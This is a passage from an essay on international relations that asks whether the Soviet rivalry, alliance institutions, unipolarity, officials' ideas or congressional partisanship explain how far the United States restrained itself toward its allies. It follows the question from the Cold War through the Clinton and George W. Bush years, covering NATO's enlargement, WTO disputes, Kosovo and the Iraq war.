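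Trachtenberg thinks NATO made the American commitment firmer, which gave countries away from the front line more freedom to oppose Washington without fear of abandonment. He disagrees with de Gaulle, who called the alliance a device for hiding an American stranglehold on Europe. France's departure from the military command supports Trachtenberg. This effect was institutional, but it worked through the allies' confidence rather than through rules that the United States had to obey.

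Economic rules also failed to restrain the United States when they became expensive to follow. In August 1971, the Nixon administration stopped exchanging dollars for gold and did not consult its allies first, although the Soviet rivalry continued and the Bretton Woods institutions were still in place.

In most of these disputes, the result depended on which side needed the other's cooperation more. Washington gave way when it wanted an ally to do something only the ally could do, such as raise an army or ratify a treaty. It usually got its way when the ally needed American money or protection more urgently. The Soviet threat increased both kinds of need, so it could strengthen either side.

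### Did restraint follow each ally's value?

A supporter of the threat explanation can reply that the Soviet rivalry gave Washington a reason to treat allies well in proportion to their value. Western Europe had industry, soldiers and a border with the Soviet bloc, while Guatemala had none of these. Portugal is good evidence for this view. It was neither strong nor democratic, but it could refuse to renew the lease on American bases in the Azores. The Kennedy administration wanted to keep those bases, so in the early 1960s it softened its criticism of Portuguese colonial rule in Africa.

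Japan is a harder test of whether an ally's value determined American restraint. It was the only major industrial power in Asia, and American strategists badly wanted to keep it out of the Soviet camp, so on that view it should have fared about as well as West Germany. It did in economic matters, where the United States opened its market to Japanese goods, tolerated many Japanese import barriers, and helped Japan join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1955 despite European resistance.

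Japan's value to the United States explains why Washington wanted it to prosper, but not why it had so much less influence than West Germany over its own defence. The 1951 security treaty let American forces stay in Japan without clearly obliging them to defend it. They could help put down large riots if the Japanese government asked, and Japan could not offer bases to another country without American consent. The United States also kept control of Okinawa until 1972. Japan probably had less influence partly because there was no Asian NATO and partly because it negotiated the treaty while still under American occupation.

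The treaty's revision in 1960, however, lends the threat explanation some support. American officials worried that resentment of the treaty would push Japan towards neutrality. They agreed to an explicit promise to defend the country, dropped the clause on riots, and accepted consultation before major changes in how they used their bases. Japan had been valuable throughout the 1950s, but its influence grew once it had recovered its independence and could plausibly refuse to cooperate.

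Latin America only partly fits the reply. Most of its governments could add little to American strength, and Washington showed them little restraint, but low value explains neglect better than intervention. If Guatemala hardly mattered, Washington had no obvious reason to overthrow its president. A defender of the threat explanation has to distinguish what an ally contributes from the harm it could do by changing sides. West Germany could contribute a large army, and a government installed by a coup would have struggled to raise one. Washington mainly wanted Guatemala to be free of communists, which a compliant dictator could achieve. This distinction lets the explanation cover both cases, but it now predicts that rivalry produces restraint only where the leading state needs willing help, and coercion where obedience is enough.

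American interventions before the Cold War are another reason not to blame the Soviet Union too much. As War on the Rocks recounts, American forces seized the Mexican port of Veracruz and occupied the Dominican Republic for eight years, long before the rivalry with Moscow. Franklin Roosevelt then renounced armed intervention in Latin America in 1933, and his government largely kept the promise. Latin American governments were therefore safer from Washington in the 1930s, when the United States had no peer rival, than in the 1950s and 1960s. The restraint of the 1930s did not immediately return as the Soviet threat ended. In December 1989, six weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, American troops invaded Panama and removed its ruler.

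## Did restraint survive the loss of the rival in the 1990s?

Most of the organisations Washington had built up during the Cold War carried on after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and NATO even grew. Several prominent realists had expected otherwise, and their failed forecasts became a standard argument for the institutional explanation. But those forecasts were mostly about whether alliances would last and whether new powers would rise, not about how the United States would treat its partners. Its record on that is more mixed.

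### What the realists forecast

In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) considered what would happen if Soviet troops left Eastern Europe, American and British troops then left Germany, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact dissolved or survived only on paper. Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy would become Europe's major powers. He expected more crises and wars in Europe than there had been since 1945, though probably fewer than in the first half of the century. He therefore advised Washington not to withdraw completely, and thought Europe would be safer if Germany acquired a secure nuclear deterrent.

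Russia withdrew its last troops from Germany in 1994, but the American withdrawal in this scenario never happened, and about 100,000 American troops stayed in Europe. The peace among the major European powers therefore does not show that Mearsheimer was wrong about a Europe without American troops. He did predict in a footnote that the Germans would probably reject NATO in its existing form once the Soviet threat had gone, but they kept it. He was partly right that old feuds among the nationalities of Eastern Europe would revive, since Yugoslavia broke up in a series of wars.

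Waltz made a less conditional forecast. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he argued that other states would eventually balance American power, and he named Japan, China and either Germany or a West European state as likely new great powers. He thought NATO would last for some years but not indefinitely.

In 2000 Waltz maintained that events had borne him out "in a basic sense", because nobody could say any longer whom NATO was guaranteeing its members against. As evidence he cited the summer of 1990, when NATO announced that it would draw up new force plans and its main European members cut their forces within weeks, without waiting for the plans. He also admitted that realists had been wrong to expect NATO's end, and he blamed the mistake on "an underestimation of America's folly". But if a dominant state can ignore the pressures that realism describes for as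 long as it likes, realism is a poor guide to what that state will do.

In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Layne predicted that new great powers would end American unipolarity between 2000 and 2010. By 2006 he accepted that he and Waltz had "obviously" been wrong. He thought they had overlooked second-rank powers' reasons for siding with the United States and the domestic problems that weakened Russia, China, Germany and Japan. He also thought they had failed to see that balancing against a state that already dominates is harder than stopping one that is still rising. He still stood by the reasoning and saw China's rise as its gradual fulfilment, a theme he returned to in *The US–Chinese power shift and the end of the Pax Americana* (2018).

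| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer, 1990: Europe would be less stable if the superpowers left | The Americans stayed; Yugoslavia broke up in war, but the major powers did not fight each other | Mostly untested, but wrong about Germany and NATO |
| Waltz, 1993: NATO would dwindle and eventually disappear | NATO grew from 16 members to 19 in 1999 and 32 in 2024 | Wrong about its survival |
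| Layne, 1993: new great powers would end unipolarity between 2000 and 2010 | The United States still had no equal in 2010, when China became the second-largest economy | Wrong about the date, perhaps right about the direction |

Other scholars who took power just as seriously made better forecasts. Soon after Mearsheimer's forecast, Van Evera argued in *Primed for Peace* that Europe would probably stay peaceful, and Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. The failed forecasts therefore discredit a theory about how quickly states balance against a leader more than they discredit the threat explanation. The threat explanation predicts that Washington would treat its allies worse after 1991, which could have happened even if NATO survived.

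### Why NATO lasted

Ikenberry treats the survival of Western institutions as evidence that their logic was at least partly independent of the Cold War. Many observers had expected multilateral institutions to break down, regional blocs to form, and Germany and Japan to start balancing against the United States. None of this happened, even though NATO had no obvious function left.

He also credits the institutions with helping to end the Cold War peacefully. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of a weakened Soviet Union. But within a decade NATO admitted three former members of the Warsaw Pact. Waltz reports that many Russians thought this broke promises made to Moscow in 1990 and 1991, though historians still argue about what anyone promised. If Soviet leaders did rely on Western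 institutions to restrain the West, that restraint was fairly weak.

Waltz thinks NATO survived because Washington kept it as a way to direct Europe's foreign and military policies. He accepts that most of the 2,640 officials at NATO's headquarters in 1993 presumably wanted to keep their jobs, but he thinks governments decide the fate of alliances. In 1991 Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, wrote to European governments to warn them against forming independent positions on defence. France and Germany had hoped to build a European defence organisation around the Western European Union, a small and mostly dormant alliance. When European leaders agreed on the Maastricht Treaty that December, they described the Western European Union as a pillar of NATO as well as the defence arm of the new European Union, and President George H. W. Bush said he was pleased.

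In *Eastbound and down*, Shifrinson (2020) finds a similar motive behind NATO's enlargement. Using newer evidence, he concludes that American support for enlargement began under Bush, between 1990 and 1992, and not in the Clinton administration's debates of the mid-1990s, as most historians had thought. He argues that officials saw enlargement as a way to preserve American pre-eminence and suppress Soviet and Western European alternatives to it. On this reading, Washington was trying to keep its allies from acquiring an exit option, which the threat explanation treats as one of their main sources of influence.

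Later events in the alliance lend some support to Waltz and Shifrinson. In 1995 France began returning to NATO's military command, which it had left in 1966. In return, it asked for a European officer to take over the southern command in Naples. Washington refused because that command included the American fleet in the Mediterranean, and France stayed outside for another decade. Enlargement was also mainly an American project. Most existing members opposed it and gave way only after American pressure, according to American Diplomacy's *Has NATO Enlargement Enhanced US National Security* (2024). Once they had accepted enlargement, France and several others wanted to invite Romania and Slovenia along with the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. Washington announced before the Madrid summit of 1997 that it would support only the last three, and only those three joined in 1999.

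But control explains only part of NATO's survival, because the Europeans also wanted the Americans to stay. Waltz quotes a senior European diplomat as saying, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." The French and the Germans distrusted each other's leadership, and a distant leader seemed safer to both. The three new members had campaigned hard for admission. An alliance can help its leader keep control and still have the willing support of its weaker members, which is roughly the bargain Ikenberry describes. NATO's survival fits his account and Waltz's about equally well.

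The more useful evidence is what Washington did with NATO. In his National Interest essay *The Ties That Fray*, Walt warned that the alliance might keep its formal structure, and even continue to add members, while the cooperation behind it weakened. He thought that the Soviet threat, America's economic stake in Europe and a generation of leaders devoted to the Atlantic community had held the partnership together, and that all three were disappearing. If he was right, the number of NATO members is a poor measure of restraint.

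NATO enlargement was generous to the three countries that joined, which the United States promised to defend, but much less generous to Russia. Goldgeier and Taylor (2026) recall that George Kennan warned it would damage Russian democracy and bring back the atmosphere of the Cold War. A year later, the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Kennan's biographer, listed basic principles of strategy, including treating former enemies magnanimously, and complained that enlargement violated every one. In Ikenberry's theory, a victor has to reassure other states, including its defeated rival, but Washington gave more weight to the wishes of Russia's former allies and to its own influence in Europe than to Russian fears.

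### How Washington treated its allies

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in January 1995, is the best evidence that the United States still accepted rules that bound it too. Under the older trade agreement, a ruling took effect only if every member agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could block it. Under WTO rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

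Washington had pushed for the change, while the European Union had doubts because it had benefited from the power to block. The Americans expected to win more cases than they lost, and they soon won two cases, against European restrictions on bananas and on hormone-treated beef. But the first ruling under the new system, after complaints from Venezuela and Brazil, went against American standards for imported petrol, and the American government changed the standards. The European Commission then searched American law for other weaknesses and won a case against a large tax break for exporters.

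These rules restrained the United States more than most Cold War rules had, and Washington accepted them without pressure from a rival. But the WTO cannot force a government to obey. It can only allow the winner of a case to retaliate with tariffs, which could hurt American exporters badly if the winner was the European Union but not if it was Venezuela. Congress also reserved the right to vote every five years on leaving. And the negotiations had started in 1986, when the Soviet Union was still a rival, so the WTO is partly a product of the Cold War.

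The WTO's new rules did not stop Washington from threatening its allies. In May 1995, four months after the WTO opened, the Clinton administration said it would impose 100 per cent tariffs on Japanese luxury cars unless Japan bought more American cars and parts. Japan complained to the WTO, and the two governments settled the dispute hours before the tariffs were due to begin. In 1996 Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which penalised foreign companies, many of them Canadian or European, for using property that Cuba had confiscated from Americans. When the European Union challenged the law at the WTO, the American government claimed the matter concerned national security and refused to take part. The two sides then reached a compromise under which President Clinton kept suspending the most contentious part of the law.

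This coercion probably predated the Soviet collapse. Washington had bullied Japan over cars, steel and semiconductors throughout the 1980s, when Soviet power was still formidable. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno has argued that after the Cold War the United States reassured its allies on security while competing hard with them in trade. His argument fits the record well. In 1995 Japan worried about its car exports, but not about whether American troops would leave.

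Washington still listened to its allies on military questions. In May 1993 Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, toured European capitals with a plan to lift the arms embargo on Bosnia's government and bomb the Bosnian Serbs. Britain and France refused because their peacekeepers in Bosnia would have been easy targets for revenge, and Washington dropped the plan. This resembles the Cold War cases in which Washington let an ally's refusal stand, though Clinton had doubts about the plan by then, so he may have given up little by dropping it. In late 1994, under pressure from Congress, the United States stopped helping to enforce the embargo, which annoyed the same allies.

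The United States also continued to pay more than most of its allies for the common defence, but less than before, and it cut its forces in Europe by about two thirds. Other governments contributed about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, including large sums from Germany and Japan, which sent no combat troops. Washington had asked rich allies to pay more during much of the Cold War, and Germany and Japan did so after it ended, although they needed American protection less.

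### Rules for the whole world

Lists of unilateral American actions in the 1990s consist mostly of treaties that Washington refused to join. Almost all of these treaties concerned rules for the whole world, while the puzzle of American restraint is about how Washington treated its allies. The table separates global treaties from dealings with allies.

| Case | Whom it mainly concerned | What the United States did |
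|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | The whole world | Obtained the Security Council's authorisation |
| WTO, from 1995 | Allies and the whole world | Accepted rulings that it could not block |
| NATO enlargement, 1999 | Allies, and Russia | Led it despite the doubts of most allies |
| United Nations dues | The whole world | Withheld more than $1 billion |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | The whole world, though most allies joined | Refused to sign |
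| International Criminal Court, 1998 | The whole world, though most allies joined | Voted against the court's statute |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | The whole world, though allies asked for it | Signed it; the Senate then rejected it |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Allies and the whole world | Fought with NATO's approval but not the Security Council's |

The United States showed restraint in the Gulf War, but the Soviet Union still existed at the time. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, Bush went to the United Nations Security Council, which authorised force in November by 12 votes to 2. He later gave the limits of this mandate as one reason for stopping once Kuwait was free, though he also feared a long occupation of Iraq. Bush needed Soviet consent to avoid a veto, and he also needed Saudi bases and other countries' money. His government had so much to gain from consultation that it would probably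 have consulted whether or not it felt bound to.

Congress began withholding United Nations dues in the mid-1980s, at a tense point in the Cold War, so the loss of the rival cannot have started the practice. The unpaid dues of the 1990s are therefore weaker evidence of change than they seem. By the late 1990s the United States owed the United Nations well over $1 billion and was close to losing its vote in the General Assembly. In 1999 Congress used these arrears to seek better terms. It offered to pay most of what it thought the country owed if other members accepted reforms and a smaller American share of the budget, and in December 2000 they cut that share from 25 to 22 per cent.

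More than 120 governments signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines at Ottawa in December 1997. Washington had asked for a temporary exception for Korea, where it relied on mines to slow a North Korean attack, and did not sign when the others refused. Every other NATO member except Turkey signed. Seven months later, at Rome, 120 governments voted to create the International Criminal Court. The United States and six others voted against it. Washington mainly feared the court might prosecute American soldiers. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48; approval required two thirds. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany had publicly urged senators to approve it a few days earlier.

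If restraint is measured by accepting common rules, these refusals count against the United States. But Washington did not dominate its allies, who remained free to join all three agreements, and it broke no promise by staying out. It also kept to the moratorium on nuclear tests it had begun in 1992, so the Senate's vote embarrassed the president but had less effect on American policy.

Such refusals were not new. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 but did not ratify it until 1988. Ronald Reagan rejected the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, and in 1985 his government stopped accepting the general jurisdiction of the World Court after Nicaragua sued over American support for rebels there. A fair comparison has to set the treaties the United States refused in the 1990s against its already patchy Cold War record.

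### Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. The Security Council did not authorise the war, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. Russia had become a tacit protector of the Serbs during the earlier war in Bosnia, and The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?* attributed this to great-power politics more than to any long-standing bond between Slavs. Two days into the bombing, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that it stop, but only China and Namibia voted with Russia.

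The Kosovo war broke the rule that a state needs the UN Security Council's permission to use force except in self-defence. But Washington was fairly accommodating towards its allies. All nineteen NATO members had to approve the campaign. The United States flew most of the missions, yet it let France hold up strikes on some bridges and other targets in Belgrade, which infuriated the American general in charge of the bombing. The Americans did keep separate orders for their stealth aircraft and some other weapons, much as they had kept a separate command for Berlin around 1960.

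The United Nations did not stop the United States from going to war over Kosovo, but NATO's procedures limited how it fought. Washington bypassed the Security Council, where its opponents had a veto, and worked through an alliance of its friends. A supporter of Ikenberry can point to the targets that France blocked. A sceptic can reply that Washington needed European bases and approval for this war, and did not have to give up anything essential to get them.

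Even so, the war frightened people who were in no danger from it. In the introduction to *America Unrivaled*, a book on unipolarity, Ikenberry (2002) wrote that the bombing strengthened a sense of unchecked American power, and that some European diplomats had begun to speak of a "hyperpower". In May 1999, students at the Oxford Union debated whether the United States was a rogue state and voted that it was not.

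### Why nobody balanced

Other great powers might have armed or formed an alliance against the United States if it had behaved badly enough, but none did in the 1990s. Ikenberry sees this as a sign that others found American power unusually acceptable. Wohlforth offers a simpler explanation, that balancing becomes too expensive to attempt once enough power is concentrated in the leading state. According to *America Unrivaled*, the American economy grew by 27 per cent between 1990 and 1998, the European Union's by 15 per cent and Japan's by 9 per cent. American output therefore rose by about a tenth relative to Europe's and about a sixth relative to Japan's. The United States also accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the world's spending on military research.

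Mastanduno puts more weight on reassurance. In a passage that Ikenberry quotes, he observes that Germany and Japan were determined to keep their Cold War ties to the United States, and that many governments in Europe and Asia worried less about American dominance than about the United States "drifting away". The size of America's lead in power cannot easily explain that worry. A government that put up with American troops only because resistance was too difficult would hardly have feared their departure.

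Still, fear of abandonment is better evidence of how much allies valued American protection than of how well Washington treated them. If Wohlforth is right that the American lead was too large for anyone to challenge, other states would not have balanced against the United States whether or not it restrained itself. The absence of balancing is thus poor evidence of restraint, however one explains it.

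Layne looks for milder forms of resistance. Some scholars use the term "soft balancing" for the use of diplomacy, international law and institutions to hinder the leading state. Layne adds "leash-slipping", in which allies who do not fear an American attack build up their forces so that they can act independently. The European Union's 1999 plan for a force of 60,000 troops, prompted largely by its dependence on the Americans over Kosovo, looks like an example. But Waltz notes that European governments had made similar resolutions after the Gulf War, with few results.

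### Did other countries provoke the refusals?

In a Hoover Institution essay written after the Iraq War, John Van Oudenaren argues that unipolarity did not make the United States unilateral, because any great power can choose to act alone or with others. He cites France, which repeatedly defied common rules during the Cold War, when it was weak, but championed multilateralism in the 1990s. He adds that the United States was most multilateral in the 1940s, when it was strongest.

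He then offers a different explanation. The first Bush administration and the early Clinton administration proposed many multilateral schemes, but many of them favoured the United States. America's original nuclear test ban proposal would have let existing nuclear powers continue very small tests. Other governments found it hard to oppose such schemes outright, so they learned to rework them to remove the American advantage. Non-nuclear states demanded a ban on all tests, and Clinton agreed, which won support abroad but doomed the treaty in the Senate. At Ottawa and Rome, coalitions of governments and campaign groups wrote treaties that gave the United States no special place. Washington then had to either accept rules it thought dangerous or appear unilateralist.

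The timing supports Van Oudenaren's account. If a large lead in power had been enough to make Washington refuse treaties, the refusals should have started in 1992. Instead, Washington helped write the ban on chemical weapons and signed it in 1993, and the Senate approved it in 1997. The conspicuous refusals came between 1997 and 1999. His account of the test ban also shows how a concession to foreign governments could make a treaty impossible to ratify at home.

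But his explanation does not rule out unipolarity as a cause. By his own account, President Chirac of France wanted multilateral rules to contain the world's only superpower. Canada and the European allies could press ahead with a landmine treaty over American objections about Korea partly because they no longer depended on American troops to hold off a Soviet army. The loss of the rival may have led to the refusals indirectly, by making allies more willing to write rules that Washington disliked. Skidmore's point about the Cold War also applies, since allies had less reason to keep tolerating American exemptions.

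The treaties' terms were mostly the same for the United States as for everyone else. Van Oudenaren treats this as a trap, and the same rules did carry greater risks for a country with soldiers stationed around the world. But a strong state shows very little restraint if it obeys common rules only when they include an exception for it.

Domestic politics probably mattered as much as either the lead or the allies. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and only four Republican senators voted for the test ban, which Britain, France and Germany had asked the Senate to approve. Anticommunism no longer pushed conservatives towards foreign commitments, but they still supported some. In April 1998 the Senate voted 80 to 19 to enlarge NATO, which meant promising to defend Poland.

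## Did unipolarity cause the unilateralism of the 2000s?

Within three years of George W. Bush becoming president in January 2001, his government had rejected or left several international agreements, put tariffs on its allies' steel and invaded Iraq over French and German objections. Unipolarity is an obvious possible cause, because the United States had been without a peer rival for about a decade by then. Three other possible causes appeared at around the same time: a new group of officials with firm ideas, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a more partisan Congress.

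### What the Bush administration did

In March 2001 Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In December he announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow had agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. The withdrawal was legal because the treaty allowed either side to leave after six months' notice, which Bush gave.

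In May 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that it no longer considered itself bound by President Clinton's signature of the statute of the International Criminal Court. It then asked other governments, one at a time, to promise never to hand Americans over to the court, and about 100 agreed. Congress had passed a law cutting off military aid to members of the court that refused, and in July 2003 the administration suspended military aid to some 35 countries. The law exempted NATO members and other major allies such as Japan, though several East European countries that were about to join NATO lost aid for some months. The United States was again dealing with weaker states separately, as it had in Asia in the 1950s, and it was mainly coercing the states it needed least.

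The National Security Strategy of September 2002 claimed a right to act alone and to attack before a threat had fully formed. It also said American forces should be strong enough to discourage any other state from trying to match them. The same document promised cooperation with other great powers, but foreign governments paid more attention to the first two claims.

Allied opposition made the March 2003 invasion of Iraq harder and more expensive and affected how Washington went about it, but did not prevent it. Ikenberry thinks Bush took the matter to the United Nations in September 2002 because his government sensed the drawbacks of acting alone (*Is American Multilateralism in Decline?*). Bush later justified the war with existing United Nations resolutions rather than his new strategy, although the Security Council had not explicitly authorised it. Turkey's parliament refused to let about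 62,000 American troops attack from Turkish soil. According to Daalder and Lindsay's *America Unbound* (2003), Poland was one of only two European countries that contributed troops. Other governments had paid most of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, but American taxpayers paid most of the cost of this one.

The allies did change American policy on steel. In March 2002 Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many steel imports, which hurt producers in Europe, Japan and South Korea. Many American steelworkers lived in states he hoped to win in 2004. The European Union and others complained to the WTO, whose appeals judges ruled against the United States in November 2003. The Europeans then prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products such as Florida oranges that came from politically important states. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December, more than a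 year before they were due to end.

President George W. Bush said the steel tariffs had served their purpose, and American firms that bought steel had also complained about them. Still, the WTO had helped to change the policy of a state without a rival. The complainant's size also mattered. In 2005 the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on internet gambling. The WTO later let it retaliate by $21 million a year, which Washington could easily ignore, and the two governments never settled the dispute.

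### How much was new?

Many of these policies continued or intensified those of the 1990s. The Clinton administration had already stayed out of some agreements that Bush later rejected more bluntly.

| | Under Clinton | Under Bush |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Signed it but never sent it to the Senate | Rejected it |
| International Criminal Court | Signed the statute but advised against ratifying it | Renounced the signature and sought immunity for Americans |
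| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Kept it while asking Russia to amend it | Left it |
| Steel | Opposed general import quotas but restricted two products | Imposed broad tariffs, then withdrew them |
| Force without the Security Council's explicit approval | Bombed Iraq in 1998 and Serbia in 1999 | Invaded Iraq |

In a Hoover Institution essay, Van Oudenaren attributes some of the outcry over Bush to style, since Bush harshly rejected arrangements that Clinton had never really embraced but was unwilling to repudiate. Leffler (2009) also argues, in *Think Again*, that Bush departed less from his predecessors than his critics or supporters claimed.

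Skidmore attributes the continuity to the end of the Cold War. He argues that the United States had always made rules more than it followed them. While it faced the Soviet threat, it still supplied public goods through institutions. Once that threat was gone, it became less willing to do so, and other states became less willing to tolerate its exemptions from the rules. Presidents also found it harder to resist powerful domestic interests that multilateral commitments would hurt.

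Skidmore supports this with sixteen case studies from several policy areas under Clinton, Bush and Barack Obama. The three presidents had very different beliefs, so their similar conduct is good evidence against attributing American unilateralism to one administration's ideas. It is weaker evidence that the Soviet collapse was the cause, because none of the three faced a Soviet rival. Showing that requires comparing them with Cold War presidents, who also refused treaties and pressed allies over trade. In the 1980s, for example, Reagan's government persuaded Japan, South Korea and others to limit their steel exports to the United States.

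The comparison with Clinton also shows that unipolarity does not fully explain Bush's unilateralism. Failing to ratify a treaty harms other governments less than cutting off their aid, and bombing Iraq for four days, as Clinton did, is very different from invading it. Both presidents led a country in much the same international position, so something else must explain the difference.

### The attacks of September 2001

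The attacks cannot explain the rejection of Kyoto, which came six months earlier. Bush had also promised missile defences during his election campaign, and he said in May 2001 that the United States needed to move beyond the limits of the 1972 treaty. The attacks do much more to explain the 2002 strategy and the invasion of Iraq, which few Americans would probably have supported without them.

On 12 September 2001 NATO's members invoked their promise of mutual defence for the first time. The United States accepted some help, including radar aircraft to patrol American skies, but did not want to run the war in Afghanistan through the alliance. Although it had a new enemy and willing allies, it chose to act largely by itself.

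The United States acted unilaterally in the 2000s despite the threat from al-Qaeda, which is evidence against the view that any threat makes a powerful state moderate. The threat explanation can still hold, because it depends on a threat that makes allies' strength valuable. Al-Qaeda had no tank divisions, so the United States did not need a German army to help hold them off. Kupchan and Trubowitz point out that raids on terrorist networks need secrecy and a single command, which favours acting alone, whereas sharing intelligence, policing and freezing terrorists' money require other governments. Cooperation did increase in those three areas, where Washington needed help and consulted most.

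Sarah Kreps gives another reason for the choice in *Coalitions of Convenience* (2011), a study of American interventions after the Cold War. She argues that even a superpower has strong reasons to want partners, who share the burden of a war and make it look more legitimate. But partners take time to recruit and consult, and a government that fears another attack next month will not accept a delay that it would accept if the threat were distant.

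Haiti in 1994 fits her argument well. The United States could have removed the military rulers alone, but it obtained the Security Council's authorisation and recruited other countries for the force. The rulers posed no urgent danger to Americans, and Washington wanted the United Nations to take over the peacekeeping afterwards. Seven years later, in Afghanistan, the United States had the same lead in power but was in a hurry.

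Impatience plays much the same role in Kreps's argument as in the earlier worked example, where a leading state that cared less about the future exploited its ally regardless of the rival or the institutions. The argument fits Iraq less well, because Bush's government spent more than a year preparing for that war and its allies disputed whether Iraq was an urgent threat. Officials' existing beliefs partly determined how long they thought they could wait.

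### The officials' ideas

Several of Bush's officials had distrusted international rules for years. In 2000 John Bolton, who later joined the State Department, wrote that "globalists" were belittling American popular sovereignty. Ikenberry traces the administration's dislike of arms control to conservatives who had opposed Nixon's agreements with Moscow in the 1970s. Unipolarity did not create these ideas, since they predate it.

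Some critics attributed nearly all of the unilateralism to George W. Bush's own choices. Brookings' *Unilateralism* (2007) calls his father an "arch-multilateralist" and him an "arch-unilateralist". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their personal beliefs, because the father went to war with Iraq while the Soviet Union still held a veto in the Security Council, and the son did so more than eleven years after it had collapsed. A contributor to The American Interest's *AI Symposium* (2005; "AI" stands for the magazine's name) doubted that domestic politics had left the president no choice, and called the damage from rejecting Kyoto "as enormous as it was unnecessary".

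Public opinion gives that view some support. In a 2002 survey that Ikenberry cites, 71 per cent of Americans wanted their country to solve international problems with other countries, and only 17 per cent wanted it to act as the leading superpower. Most favoured joining both the Kyoto Protocol and the International Criminal Court. But voters rarely choose a president based on such treaties, so Bush was free to ignore their preferences.

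Ikenberry accepts that unipolarity made the officials' ideas more important. A state in a close contest with a rival suffers for its mistakes, which limits how far its leaders can follow their own theories. After 1991 the United States was so far ahead that the "passing views" of a few senior officials could shape world politics. On this account, unipolarity and ideas were both causes of the unilateralism, since unipolarity gave the ideas more influence.

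### Did Congress lose its bipartisan centre?

Kupchan and Trubowitz give domestic politics a larger role. They think America's combination of military power and international partnership depended on agreement between Democrats and Republicans, which weakened after the Vietnam War and collapsed after the Cold War. They therefore see Bush's foreign policy as a turning point that a new president could not simply reverse.

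Their main evidence is how often the parties voted together. They count a vote as bipartisan if majorities, or near majorities, of both parties were on the same side. Between 1941 and 1968, almost three quarters of foreign policy votes were bipartisan, compared with about half of domestic ones. The share fell after 1970, recovered a little in the early 1980s, and reached its lowest point since the war in the mid-1990s.

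They blame unipolarity for some of the unilateralism of the 2000s, but they think historians may eventually decide that domestic changes mattered more. The South moved from the Democrats to the Republicans, and moderates in both parties lost their seats. The industrial Northeast and Midwest lost many jobs to globalisation, so regions that had once championed open trade turned against it. Most of these changes began before 1991.

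Chaudoin, Milner and Tingley object in their 2010 reply, *The Center Still Holds*, that the measure mixes very different kinds of vote. A vote on a bill's final passage shows what a member thinks of the policy, while a procedural vote, such as one on whether to extend a debate, mostly shows party discipline. Procedural votes made up almost 30 per cent of their data for the House of Representatives from 1953 to 2003. The table gives their results for foreign policy.

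| Kind of House vote | How often it was bipartisan | Trend from 1970 to 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Final passage | About 80 per cent | No significant change |
| Amendments | 30 to 40 per cent | No significant change |
| Procedural | An estimated 70 per cent in 1970, 30 per cent in 2003 | Significant fall |

The House also changed its rules in 1971 and introduced electronic voting in 1973, after which it voted on far more amendments. The increase in amendment votes alone could lower the overall share of votes that are bipartisan. Suppose the House holds ten final votes, eight of them bipartisan, and ten amendment votes, four of them bipartisan. The overall share is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. If the number of amendment votes rises to 30 and members behave exactly as before, the share falls to 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent.

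Chaudoin and colleagues also compared 1980 to 1991 with 1992 to 2004. The average share of bipartisan foreign policy votes was slightly higher in the second period, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. The share of important foreign policy issues on which Congress failed to act did not increase significantly after the Cold War. Foreign policy bills kept attracting sponsors from both parties, typically about two from one party for every one from the other.

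Kupchan and Trubowitz (2010), in *The Illusion of Liberal Internationalism's Revival*, replied that this analysis did not stand up to scrutiny and that the partisan gap had continued under Obama. Later counts of bipartisan agreement vary with the votes they include. An article published by the Social Science Research Council covers 678 prominent foreign policy votes from 1991 to 2014. In 56 per cent of them, at least nine tenths of each party agreed or Congress acted without a recorded vote, and only 4 per cent set nearly all Republicans against nearly all Democrats. Democracy Digest's *Cooperation in a Polarized Age* reports a study of 424 important recorded votes from 1991 to 2020, which found that majorities of both parties agreed about half the time in each chamber.

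Chaudoin and colleagues are more convincing about the effect of the Soviet collapse, because the fall in bipartisan voting is concentrated in procedural votes and does not start in 1991. But neither side measures restraint, since two parties can agree to reject a treaty. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. A majority of Democratic senators also voted to authorise the Iraq war. Chaudoin and colleagues acknowledge that politicians may have continued to agree, but on less cooperative policies.

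The main voting measure also has little to do with treaties, because it uses House votes and only the Senate approves treaties. A Senate vote could count as bipartisan on this measure and still fall well short of the two thirds a treaty needs. If each party held 50 seats, and 60 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans supported a treaty, it would get 53 votes and fail. Presidents who expect this outcome may never submit the treaty, and then no vote appears in the data. Partisanship could therefore have hurt treaties badly without changing the averages much.

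### Thirteen years at war

In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro dates the end of the Cold War to 1989 and counts 13 of the next 22 years as years when the United States was at war, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. These two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of its total time at war.

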